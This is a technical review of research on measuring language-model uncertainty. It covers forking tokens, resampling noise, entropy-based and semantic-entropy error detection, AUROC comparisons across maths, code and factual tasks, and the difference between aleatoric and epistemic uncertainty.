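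In a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote an equation that works out to the correct option, 8.9 m/s². For the first digit of the result, it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. The base path continued with 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. This fork occurs where a reader would expect one, at the token that gives the answer.

Other forks occurred at punctuation, where a reader would be unlikely to look for them. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the outcome distribution changed at two opening parentheses, both of which introduced details that the solution didn't need. At the second, after the words "weekly consumption", the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token was the parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". The first figure is exactly seven times the second, which suggests that the model counted the days of the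 week differently in the two cases. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely outcome at the start but disappeared partway through.

### How much of the variation was noise

If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Two neighbouring positions with identical outcome distributions will therefore often appear to differ by 10 points or more, and a plot of the estimates will be jagged even if no token affects the answer.

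*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this jaggedness is real. Silico, an autonomous AI agent, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions and two open models with 8 billion parameters. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence, because the DeepSeek model's outputs are much longer. It sampled 200 continuations for each alternative token instead of 30, and 1,000 on two of the questions. In total, the models generated 1.77 billion tokens.

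With that many samples, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp jumps, which are the genuine forks. The rest of the fluctuation was about what chance alone would produce. Pure sampling noise should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. On a log-log plot this gives a line with a slope of −0.5, and the measured slopes were between −0.48 and −0.49. The standard error falls from 9 points at 30 samples to 3.5 at 200 and 1.6 at 1,000.

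This changes how the 2024 results should be read. Bigelow and colleagues had described GPT-3.5's behaviour as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggested, and some of that chaos was probably sampling noise. Near-total collapses such as the one at "Mia Sara" are far too large to be explained this way. Smaller change points are less certain. *Forking Fast* did not rerun GPT-3.5, so there are no corrected percentages for the seven tasks. In the new data, sharp forks were fairly rare: 35 questions had a jump of at least 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 had one of at least 0.20. (A jump of 0.20 means that 20% of the probability moved from some answers to others.)

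Because the true curve is mostly smooth, samples from neighbouring positions measure nearly the same thing and can be pooled. The method in *Forking Fast* first looks for jumps and splits the text there. Within each segment, it then averages the counts from nearby positions, weighting the closest most heavily. At 30 samples per token, the pooled estimates were as accurate as raw estimates from 7.3 times as many samples. The gain was 22 times at 5 samples and only 1.6 times at 100. *Forking Fast* estimates the overall saving at roughly 15 times within smooth segments, and 4 times if the forks must be located as accurately as before.

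The savings from smoothing are smallest where accuracy matters most. Smoothed estimates were no better than raw ones around jumps of 0.15, and slightly worse around jumps of 0.20. Skipping positions to save money is also risky. With 30 samples at every fourth token, the average error near forks was 0.07, but at every sixteenth token it was 0.16, and the analysis had in effect missed the fork. The method's 90% intervals are also too narrow, containing the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. These results all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with continuations of at most 1,536 tokens, and long open-ended outputs may behave differently.

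### Does high entropy mark a fork?

Resampling takes a lot of computation and measuring entropy takes almost none, so one shortcut is to treat the steps with the highest entropy as the forks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this. It measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, produced while working through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", or words that open a new line of argument, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were the ends of words and fragments of code and formulas.

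They then set different temperatures for the high-entropy steps, those above 0.672 nats, and the low-entropy steps. Lowering the temperature only at the high-entropy steps hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the low-entropy ones. Raising it at the high-entropy steps did far less harm than raising it at the low-entropy ones, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

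RLVR normally uses every token of an answer to update the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 63.5% on the 2024 AIME problems and 56.7% on the 2025 problems, compared with 55.8% and 45.6% when trained on all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference averaged about half a point over six benchmarks. Training only on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

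These experiments show that high-entropy steps matter as a group, but they do not show that each one is a fork. Wang, Yu and colleagues call every token above their threshold a forking token, but they did not replace individual tokens and compare the final answers. Raising the temperature at those steps should give the same result even if most of the alternatives were harmless rewordings, because extra randomness does little damage where many tokens are acceptable. The loss of accuracy at lower temperatures is better evidence that some of the choices affect the answer. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the selected tokens also wrote answers that were 24% longer on average, and longer reasoning may account for part of its gain.

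Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, first identified tokens that help to plan a solution and then measured their entropy. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A typical phrase is "Let's try a different approach". More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others affected only the phrasing or the way a calculation was written out.

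The 10% figure is less damning than it sounds. Together, the two results imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of all tokens, so they would fill less than a fifth of the top 30% even if every one of them were in it. The phrase list is also incomplete by design, so it misses some planning. More importantly, a token can be a fork without being part of a plan. In the physics question above, the choice between "9" and "8" decided the answer, yet it would count as routine execution under the phrase list. The finding does show that high entropy is a poor guide to planning. But Wang, Xu and colleagues did not resample from high-entropy tokens either, so their finding doesn't show what share of those tokens are forks.

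Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, explain why connectives score so highly. At many points in a written argument, the model can either insert a connective or go straight on to the next piece of content. Let s be the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens. The entropy of the step then splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(s) + s × H(connective) + (1 − s) × H(content)

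H(s) is the uncertainty about whether a connective or a piece of content comes next. The other two terms are the uncertainty about which connective and the uncertainty about which piece of content, each weighted by the probability of that case.

Suppose that at one step the next token is equally likely to be a connective or content, with four equally likely connectives and an entropy of 0.08 nats over the content. The token entropy is about 1.43 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the choice between connective and content, 0.69 from the choice of connective, and 0.04 from the choice of content. At another step, the only possible connective has a probability of 2% and the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats, so the token entropy is about 1.41 nats. The first step has the higher token entropy, although the second has more than 16 times as much uncertainty about content.

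Among small models, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the top fifth of steps by entropy in those trained on mathematics or distilled from a larger reasoning model, but at most 3% in the much older GPT-2 and Pythia models. When Papamichalis and Ruane ranked steps by content entropy instead, only 52% to 60% of the original top fifth stayed in it for Qwen models reading the same text.

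Connectives should not be ignored altogether, however. In a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content word after it, slightly more than the result of a coin toss. "Wait" and "so" often lead to different next words, but only sampling to the end can show whether they lead to different final answers. None of the models in this study had more than 3 billion parameters.

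In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) use confidence to choose where to branch. They generate the start of one answer, select what they describe as its least confident step, sample 32 continuations from there and take a majority vote. This used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 answers from the beginning, at similar accuracy. On the 2024 AIME problems, 83% of the branch points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

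However, the printed formula seems to do the opposite of what the paper describes. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens and picks the step with the lowest average. Ten equally likely tokens give −2.3, but one token at 0.99 with the rest shared among the other nine gives −6.1, so if the code follows the formula, the system branches where the model was most confident. The choice of rule may hardly matter. In a test with a DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME problems, picking the lowest average, the highest average or the highest entropy gave 86.0% accuracy, the same as sampling from the beginning. The test offers no support for using confidence to find forks, though with only 30 problems and a majority vote over 32 answers, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

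### Grouping complete answers by meaning

Another approach is to compare complete answers and ignore individual steps. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy to measure how widely the answers vary in meaning, whatever their wording. The method samples about ten answers to the same question and uses a language model to check pairs of answers for entailment. It groups answers that imply each other, then calculates the entropy over the groups.

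Suppose ten runs of the earlier question about Scotland produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." five times, "It is Edinburgh." three times, "Edinburgh." once and "It is Glasgow." once. The entropy over the four texts is 1.17 nats. If the texts are grouped by meaning, nine runs give Edinburgh and one gives Glasgow, and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

A tiny difference in wording can also change the meaning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A measure based on word overlap would treat these answers as almost identical, but they belong in different groups.

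Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the same sampled texts. Ordinary entropy did worse because it also counts uncertainty about phrasing. The models tested were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all now old, but the same reason applies to newer models.

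The result depends on how the method groups answers. In one case, the model gave the launch date of a television service once as "1998" and twice as "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups because the year alone doesn't imply the exact date, so it flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Whether the two answers count as the same depends on what the user wanted to know.

Longer texts need an extra step. Two biographies of the same person may differ because one begins with family and the other with career, which does not affect whether the facts are right. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions.

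When the final answer is a number or a letter, simple matching can replace the entailment check. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times, extracted the final answers and calculated their entropy, which they call answer instability. They tested 130 prompts on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of 520 cases, and took the majority answer in each case as the model's response.

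| Five runs | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differed | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement among the five runs was a strong warning of error. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred when all five runs agreed, so no measure of disagreement among those runs could have caught them. Five runs can also miss instability. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all agree.

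Two other results in the paper are weaker than they look. Arana and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than answer instability, but their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact matching, which makes the two measures nearly identical by construction. Answer instability also reached an AUROC of 0.963 on prompts with a formatting rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. For those prompts, the extracted "answer" was whether the output had followed the rule. A program that can check this can detect wrong outputs directly, so it doesn't need a warning signal.

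### Location and cost

Semantic entropy and answer instability describe a prompt as a whole. They can show that a model answers Robin Tunney in some runs and Mia Sara in others, but not that the word chosen at token 34 determined the answer. This is enough to decide whether to trust an answer or send it to a person, but not which line of a program to check or which step of a solution to regenerate.

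Locating the fork took Bigelow and colleagues about a million tokens for each output they analysed, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. By contrast, token entropy needs no extra text, answer instability needs five answers, and semantic entropy needs about ten answers plus comparisons between them.

The computation required also grows with the square of the output's length, because a longer text has more positions to test and more text to generate from each one. Suppose an average of 1.5 tokens per position pass the 5% threshold, and the analysis generates 30 continuations from each. For a 200-token answer, the continuations average 100 tokens and total 900,000 tokens. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, they average 5,000 tokens and total more than 2 billion. Even a 15-fold reduction would leave far too much computation for routine use on long outputs.

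A compromise would be to select steps by their entropy and resample only from those. Resampling would remove false alarms, such as the step split between "current" and "present", but it would miss any fork that the entropy cut-off had excluded. A cut-off of 0.672 nats would skip the step in "It is Edinburgh" where the model could have written "Glasgow", because the entropy there is only 0.25 nats.

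## How well dispersion predicts errors

Wrong outputs are usually more dispersed than right ones. The difference is large enough to rank outputs by risk, but too small to pick out the wrong ones reliably. In recent studies of mathematics, code and factual questions, most AUROCs fall between 0.57 and 0.81.

### Many answers to the same question

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, answer each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 twenty times at a temperature of 1. They computed token entropy from the untruncated distribution, excluded 49 empty responses and scored the remaining 9,951.

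| Score (nats) | Average in right responses | Average in wrong responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest one-step rise in entropy | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Peak entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

These AUROCs pool the responses to all 500 questions, so they partly reflect how hard each question is. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each, with an entropy of 0.1 nats for every response to the easy one and 0.4 nats for every response to the hard one. If it gets the easy question right 90 times and the hard one 20 times, the pooled AUROC is 0.85, counting ties as half, even though entropy can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

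Wrong responses tend to have higher entropy even when compared with right responses to the same question, so question difficulty alone does not explain the link between entropy and errors. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 questions, and the wrong answers had higher mean entropy on 88% of them. The median increase was 84%, and a few very large increases raised the average to 112%.

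The 88% figure comes from comparing the average dispersion of all of a question's wrong responses with the average for all its right ones, so it is not an AUROC. Because averaging removes much of the noise, a single wrong response would have higher dispersion than a single right one less than 88% of the time.

Ding and colleagues found that wrong responses had higher entropy on questions the model usually got right. On questions it usually got wrong, the model appeared more confident in its errors. Entropy is therefore a weaker warning sign on the questions where errors are most common.

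The high temperature may have made the errors easier to detect. The model got 48% of the problems right at a temperature of 1 and 67% at 0.25, so it made over a third fewer errors when sampling was less random. An unlucky draw may leave the model continuing from an awkward prefix, which would raise entropy afterwards. The errors that remain at a low temperature are more often ones to which the model assigns high probability, and these may raise entropy less.

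### Length and timing

In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compute an instability score by adding each step's entropy to the change in the next-token distribution since the previous step, then taking the highest total in the output. To check whether the score merely reflected output length, they recomputed it from only the first 50 tokens.

On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics set, the full score had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 across six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Using only the first 50 tokens lowered the AUROC for all six models, by 0.06 to 0.09, to a range of 0.57 to 0.65. Solution length therefore does not explain the whole signal, and the score gives some warning before the solution is finished. The test can't separate the loss caused by fewer chances of a spike from the loss of real information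 in the later tokens.

On 7,405 HotpotQA questions, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.68 and hardly changed with the 50-token limit, presumably because few answers were longer than that.

Peak entropy accounts for most of the combined score's ability to predict errors. On 300 GSM8K problems with the smallest Llama model, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, peak entropy alone had 0.650, and the change between steps alone had 0.511. The last figure is close to chance, probably because large changes between steps are also common in ordinary text. After "capital" the likely next token is "of", and after "of" it is the name of a place, so the two distributions barely overlap even when nothing is wrong. Almost every output will therefore contain a change close to the maximum.

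The timing of the peak also seems to predict errors. In 100 solutions from the same model, 46% were right when the peak came in the first quarter of the text, and 14% when it came in the second half. Only 14 solutions peaked that late, and two of them were right, so two more right answers would have doubled the rate. The groups are closer in size when only the first 50 tokens are used to find the peak. Of the 47 solutions that peaked in the first half of that window, 49% were right, compared with 28% of the 53 that peaked later.

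Chen and colleagues call early instability "corrective" and late instability "destructive" because, in their view, a model needs time to recover. But an early peak may be the point where the model starts on one method when several could work, and a late peak could result from a much earlier error. The study did not test the effect of changing tokens, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

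### Programs

For code, mean entropy over the whole output predicts errors poorly. *Code Is More Than Text* compares it with the mean of the five highest token entropies, using one greedy program per problem and hidden tests to judge correctness. Averaged over four sets of Python problems, switching to the top-five mean raised the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.728 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.547 to 0.673 for Devstral Small, and from 0.483 to 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Results varied a lot between problem sets. For Qwen3-14B, the top-five score reached 0.813 on introductory problems from coding-competition sites but only 0.570 on MBPP, a set of short functions.

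A further test used Qwen3-Coder-30B in four other programming languages.

| AUROC | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Peak entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Mean of the top five | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |

The top-five mean and the peak differ by at most 0.013, so the choice of five matters little, and most of the benefit comes from ignoring routine tokens.

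Ding and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics, where the mean did better than the peak. One possible reason is that a program can fail because of one token, while a mistake in a mathematical solution tends to make many later steps uncertain. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also used different models, and the programs came from greedy decoding while the mathematical solutions came from sampling at a temperature of 1. Anyone building a detector should compare the mean and the peak on their own task.

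When a program can be run, running it gives far more information about errors than entropy does. On MBPP, *Code Is More Than Text* combined the top-five entropy score with how well several of the model's plans agreed and how many of the model's own tests the program passed. The combination had an AUROC of 0.748 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Removing entropy lowered it to 0.746, and removing the tests lowered it to 0.617.

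### Short factual answers

Mean entropy predicts errors better on short answers, which have fewer routine tokens to dilute it. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* computes the mean entropy of an answer, which it calls the "entropy production rate", from the 15 most likely tokens at each step. Across four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA but 0.63 to 0.68 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. A language model judged which answers were right, and it agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 1,333.

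For three of the four models, the score had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than SelfCheckGPT, even though it needs only one answer and SelfCheckGPT compares ten sampled answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC for one model by less than a point, so the high temperature that may have helped in the mathematics study does not seem to matter much here.

A learned version gives separate weights to the entropy contributed by the most likely token, the second most likely, and so on. It also uses the highest contribution at each rank. After training on labelled TriviaQA answers, it scored 0.82 to 0.86 on TriviaQA and, without retraining, 0.65 to 0.73 on WebQuestions. Labelled examples therefore help, but some of the gain does not carry over to new questions.

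The highest figures come from a different task, in which the models answered 50 questions about one company's annual report, both with and without the relevant page. Mean entropy distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91, which shows that entropy rises when a model lacks the information it needs. These figures don't measure error detection, because the answers were labeled by whether the page was supplied, not by whether they were right.

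The score also gives false alarms when a model is uncertain about style, mostly at the start of an answer, and it misses confident errors. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, plotted Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions and found that right answers clustered at low token entropy, along with a fair number of wrong ones.

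### Errors planted in the context

Goel and colleagues tested whether a model's output shows that the model is working from a wrong number. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong value. They compared the six surface scores described earlier, such as peak entropy and mean top-two margin, with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes before producing its output).

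Across five model variants, the best surface score distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, while the probes scored above 0.98. The models' activations therefore clearly differed when the context contained an error, but the next-token distributions hardly reflected it. This can happen because a model can assign high probability to one continuation even when it is continuing from a wrong number.

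The probes that detected the planted error were close to chance at predicting whether it would spoil an answer that the model would otherwise have got right (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The three surface scores reported for this purpose had AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.62. The probes had learned only to recognise corrupted contexts, so other probes trained on final answers might still predict failure from the same activations.

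The experiment is also a weak test of surface scores. The one ordinary instruction-following model with a reported length averaged 18 tokens per answer to corrupted problems, which leaves little text in which uncertainty could appear. For both Llama models, peak entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for detecting corruption and for predicting failure. A score that varied would be unlikely to give exactly 0.500 every time, which suggests that the recorded value was the same for every output.

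### A null result on harder problems

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) plotted token entropy over the course of right and wrong solutions to the 2024 AIME problems. Entropy fell at a similar rate in both, and they concluded that entropy alone may not be enough to signal when a model should correct itself. One of their two models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that showed a clear difference on MATH500, so the choice of model can't fully explain why the results differ.

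The difficulty of the problems probably matters more. The two models got only 7% to 17% of the AIME problems right, depending on the decoding settings. Almost all the AIME problems are ones the model usually gets wrong, and Ding and colleagues found that wrong responses had the lowest entropy on such problems. The same trend would shrink the difference between right and wrong solutions on AIME.

Wrong solutions to hard problems also tend to degenerate. In a wider analysis by Kim and colleagues, with GPT-5 as the judge, 50% to 83% of wrong responses fell into repetition, loops, invented facts or similar failures, and the share rose with difficulty. In one AIME solution, the model was still restating the same algebraic identity at "Step 245". Repeated text is very predictable, so this kind of failure would give a solution a low mean entropy.

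The two analyses also measured different things. The AIME plot shows how entropy changes with position, and Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as any text goes on. Two curves can fall at the same rate and still be at different levels. The plot also compares solutions across questions without pairing them, and at these accuracies a single run over 30 problems gives only two to five correct solutions. Kim and colleagues report no AUROC. Their result is a good reason not to assume that the MATH500 figures apply to harder problems, but it is too limited to show that entropy carries no information there.

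Chen and colleagues found a much more extreme reversal on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. The AUROC was 0.054, meaning that right answers almost always had a higher instability score than wrong ones. The explanation here is more mundane, as the model got only 8 of 300 questions right under a scoring rule that looked for a match in the first line of its output.

### Errors caught, errors missed and false alarms

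The number of errors a monitor would catch depends on its AUROC, the share of outputs that are wrong (the base rate), and the score above which it flags an output (the threshold). Mean entropy has an AUROC of 0.746 on MATH500. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, this AUROC puts the centres of the curves 0.94 standard deviations apart. The threshold and base rate then determine how many outputs the monitor flags.

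The table applies this to 1,000 outputs. The third column sets the threshold by the share of right outputs that it flags.

| AUROC | Outputs that are wrong | Right outputs flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.746 | 200 | 20% | 108 | 92 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.746 | 200 | 5% | 48 | 152 | 40 | 55% |
| 0.746 | 50 | 20% | 27 | 23 | 190 | 12% |
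| 0.65 | 200 | 20% | 77 | 123 | 160 | 32% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 20% | 147 | 53 | 160 | 48% |

In the first row, a reviewer who checks all 268 flagged outputs finds 108 of the 200 errors. Checking 268 outputs at random would find about 54, half as many. The other 92 errors are not flagged, and about one in eight unflagged outputs is wrong. A stricter threshold gives the reviewer fewer outputs to check but misses three-quarters of the errors.

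The base rate of errors matters just as much. If only 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same monitor and threshold produce seven false alarms for every error caught. A score that looks useful on a test the model often fails can therefore produce mostly false alarms on tasks the model usually gets right.

These counts would change somewhat if the actual scores did not follow bell curves, because different distributions can have the same AUROC. The threshold also has to be set using labelled outputs from the same model on the same kind of task. In the MATH500 study, a mean entropy of 0.3 nats is closer to the average for wrong responses than for correct ones, but it could be normal for a model writing fiction.

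This level of accuracy is enough to decide which outputs to review first or when to use more computation on a second attempt, but it does not justify accepting unchecked outputs when an error would have serious consequences.

### Finding the mistaken token

The studies above score whole outputs, so a high mean entropy does not show where an error occurred or whether the uncertainty came before or after it.

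The best evidence on whether dispersion shows where errors occur is indirect. Ding and colleagues used entropy to decide where to start rewriting a solution. Their baseline method repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. They added one extra rewrite for each block of text and compared ways of choosing where it should begin.

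| Where the extra rewrite begins | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No extra rewrite | 72.6% |
| A random punctuation mark | 73.2% |
| The entropy peak | 74.2% |
| A random point up to five tokens before the peak | 75.2% |
| The steepest rise in entropy up to five tokens before the peak | 77.6% |

In the last three cases, the rewrite started from the nearest earlier punctuation mark if one was close by. Using the steepest rise in entropy worked better than using the peak, which fits the idea that entropy peaks shortly after a solution has taken a wrong turn. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 to 2 points.

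The advantage mostly disappeared when Ding and colleagues added more kinds of punctuation (74.0%) or let the search go back up to 20 tokens (73.6%). Replacing entropy with the top probability (70.6%) or the top-two margin (71.8%) gave results slightly below the baseline. A successful rewrite also does not prove that it began at the mistake, because MATH500 has no labels for the first wrong token and a rewrite from any earlier point gives the model another chance to reach the right answer. On average, the full method corrected 46 of the baseline's wrong answers per run and got 21 wrong that the baseline had right.

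The entropy-production-rate study also highlights individual tokens as risky. Annotators found the highlighting acceptable in 78% of 334 samples, but they were rating whether it looked reasonable. The study did not compare the highlights with marked errors.

None of these studies directly tested how often the first wrong token is among the most dispersed steps, which would require a large set of outputs with that token marked. Until someone runs that test, a high score is a good reason to check an output but a weak guide to which part to check.

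## Errors without dispersion, and dispersion without errors

The inference from a dispersed step to a likely error rests on three premises, and each has clear exceptions:

1. *The likely tokens differ in substance.* They don't when a model divides its probability between "Saint" and "St" at the start of "Saint Petersburg".
2. *The spread reflects missing knowledge.* A model asked to name a desert animal may spread its probability widely because it knows dozens of them.
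3. *Missing knowledge produces a mistake.* A model with equal probabilities for a right and a wrong name will still pick the right one half the time, and a model that answers "I don't know" makes no false claim.

Even if the premises always held, they would show only that dispersion leads to errors. Anyone who accepts an answer because its dispersion is low is assuming the converse, that every error comes with dispersion.

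### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives four right answers a probability of 0.24 each and one wrong answer 0.04. The entropy is 1.50 nats, and the model is wrong 4% of the time. If another question has one right answer at 0.60 and one wrong answer at 0.40, the entropy is only 0.67 nats, but the model is wrong 40% of the time. Ranking the two questions by entropy therefore puts their error rates in the wrong order. The same thing can happen with mathematics problems that have several valid methods. Open requests, such as naming a cat, are the extreme case, because almost no answer would count as an error.

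*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one version had a single right answer. Another had several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out so much context that the only sensible response was to ask for clarification. GPT-5 wrote the versions, and human annotators checked and edited them.

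The table gives the prediction rejection ratio of three scores, averaged over five models. This ratio measures how well a score picks out the answers to discard. It is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
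| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy's performance dropped almost as much as token entropy's when a question had several correct answers, because correct answers such as "camel" and "scorpion" differ in meaning. Stated confidence did worse on these questions than any of the other fifteen methods tested.

Ambiguous questions caused the opposite problem. The study counted any direct answer to them as an error, but the uncertainty scores for those answers tended to be too low. One likely reason is that a model asked "When did the war end?" can pick one war and give its date with high probability.

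### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The premise about missing knowledge depends on the standard statistical distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the thing being predicted and remains however much one learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives daily weather as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and a model's wrong answer about the seventh decimal place of a number as an example of epistemic uncertainty.

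A single next-token distribution can't show whether dispersion comes from a random outcome or from the model's lack of knowledge. After "The coin landed on", a model may give "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each because both outcomes are equally likely. After "The capital of Australia is", a weak model may give "Canberra" and "Sydney" 0.5 each because it never learned the answer. Every measure of dispersion has the same value in both cases because the probabilities are identical.

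The usual way to separate the two is to compare several models, or several plausible settings of one model's parameters. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses this decomposition, which in words is:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between models

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of the models' average entropy, which is the aleatoric part, and their disagreement, which is the epistemic part. Suppose two models both give "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. Their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each model's own prediction, so the disagreement is 0. If instead one model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1 and the other gives "Sydney" a probability of 1, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each model's own entropy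 is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. With only one model, the disagreement is always 0, however large the model's epistemic uncertainty is.

Comparing models to identify epistemic uncertainty takes a lot of compute and can still give the wrong answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes epistemic uncertainty as hard to estimate, especially for very large models. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for better knowledge. If the larger model was confident at a token where the smaller one was not, the study classed the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were uncertain, it classed the uncertainty as "aleatoric-like", though the larger model might also have lacked the relevant fact.

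The distinction also applies imperfectly to language. *Why Don't You Know?* points out that a user can resolve an ambiguous question by clarifying it, and that a range of valid answers is not random noise.

### A right answer split among several spellings

Variant spellings usually cause false alarms, but under greedy decoding they can also cause errors. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.15 to each of three spellings of the right answer and 0.40 to a single wrong token, and spreads the remaining 0.15 thinly over other tokens. The right answer has a total probability of 0.45, more than any other answer, but greedy decoding picks the wrong token because it compares tokens individually.

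At a temperature of 1, sampling would choose one of the three tokens that start a right answer 45% of the time and the token that starts the wrong answer 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to about 70%, and the combined probability of the three right tokens falls to about 30%. Lowering the temperature in this case reduces dispersion but makes the error more likely.

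Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, report an example in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", each of which begins an accepted name for the building. Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", which had a probability of 0.312.

They looked for similar cases in 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, half of them base models and half "Instruct" versions trained to follow instructions. For each wrong answer to a short factual question, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. If the total was at least 0.2, they called the error a commitment failure. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest Instruct models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B Instruct.

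Those percentages do not measure how often a model had encoded the correct answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had encoded Adam Smith as the answer. The grading also accepted only listed forms of each answer, so some responses graded as errors may have been correct answers in an unlisted form.

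The other 20% are closer to the worked example, because greedy decoding chose a first token that could not begin the right answer. In all 18 models, the most likely right token had a lower probability in these failures than in correct answers that also passed the 0.2 cut-off. For Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, the averages were 0.26 and 0.78. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because no right token can have a probability above 0.5 when a wrong token is the most likely. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, since the right answer's total probability was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers.

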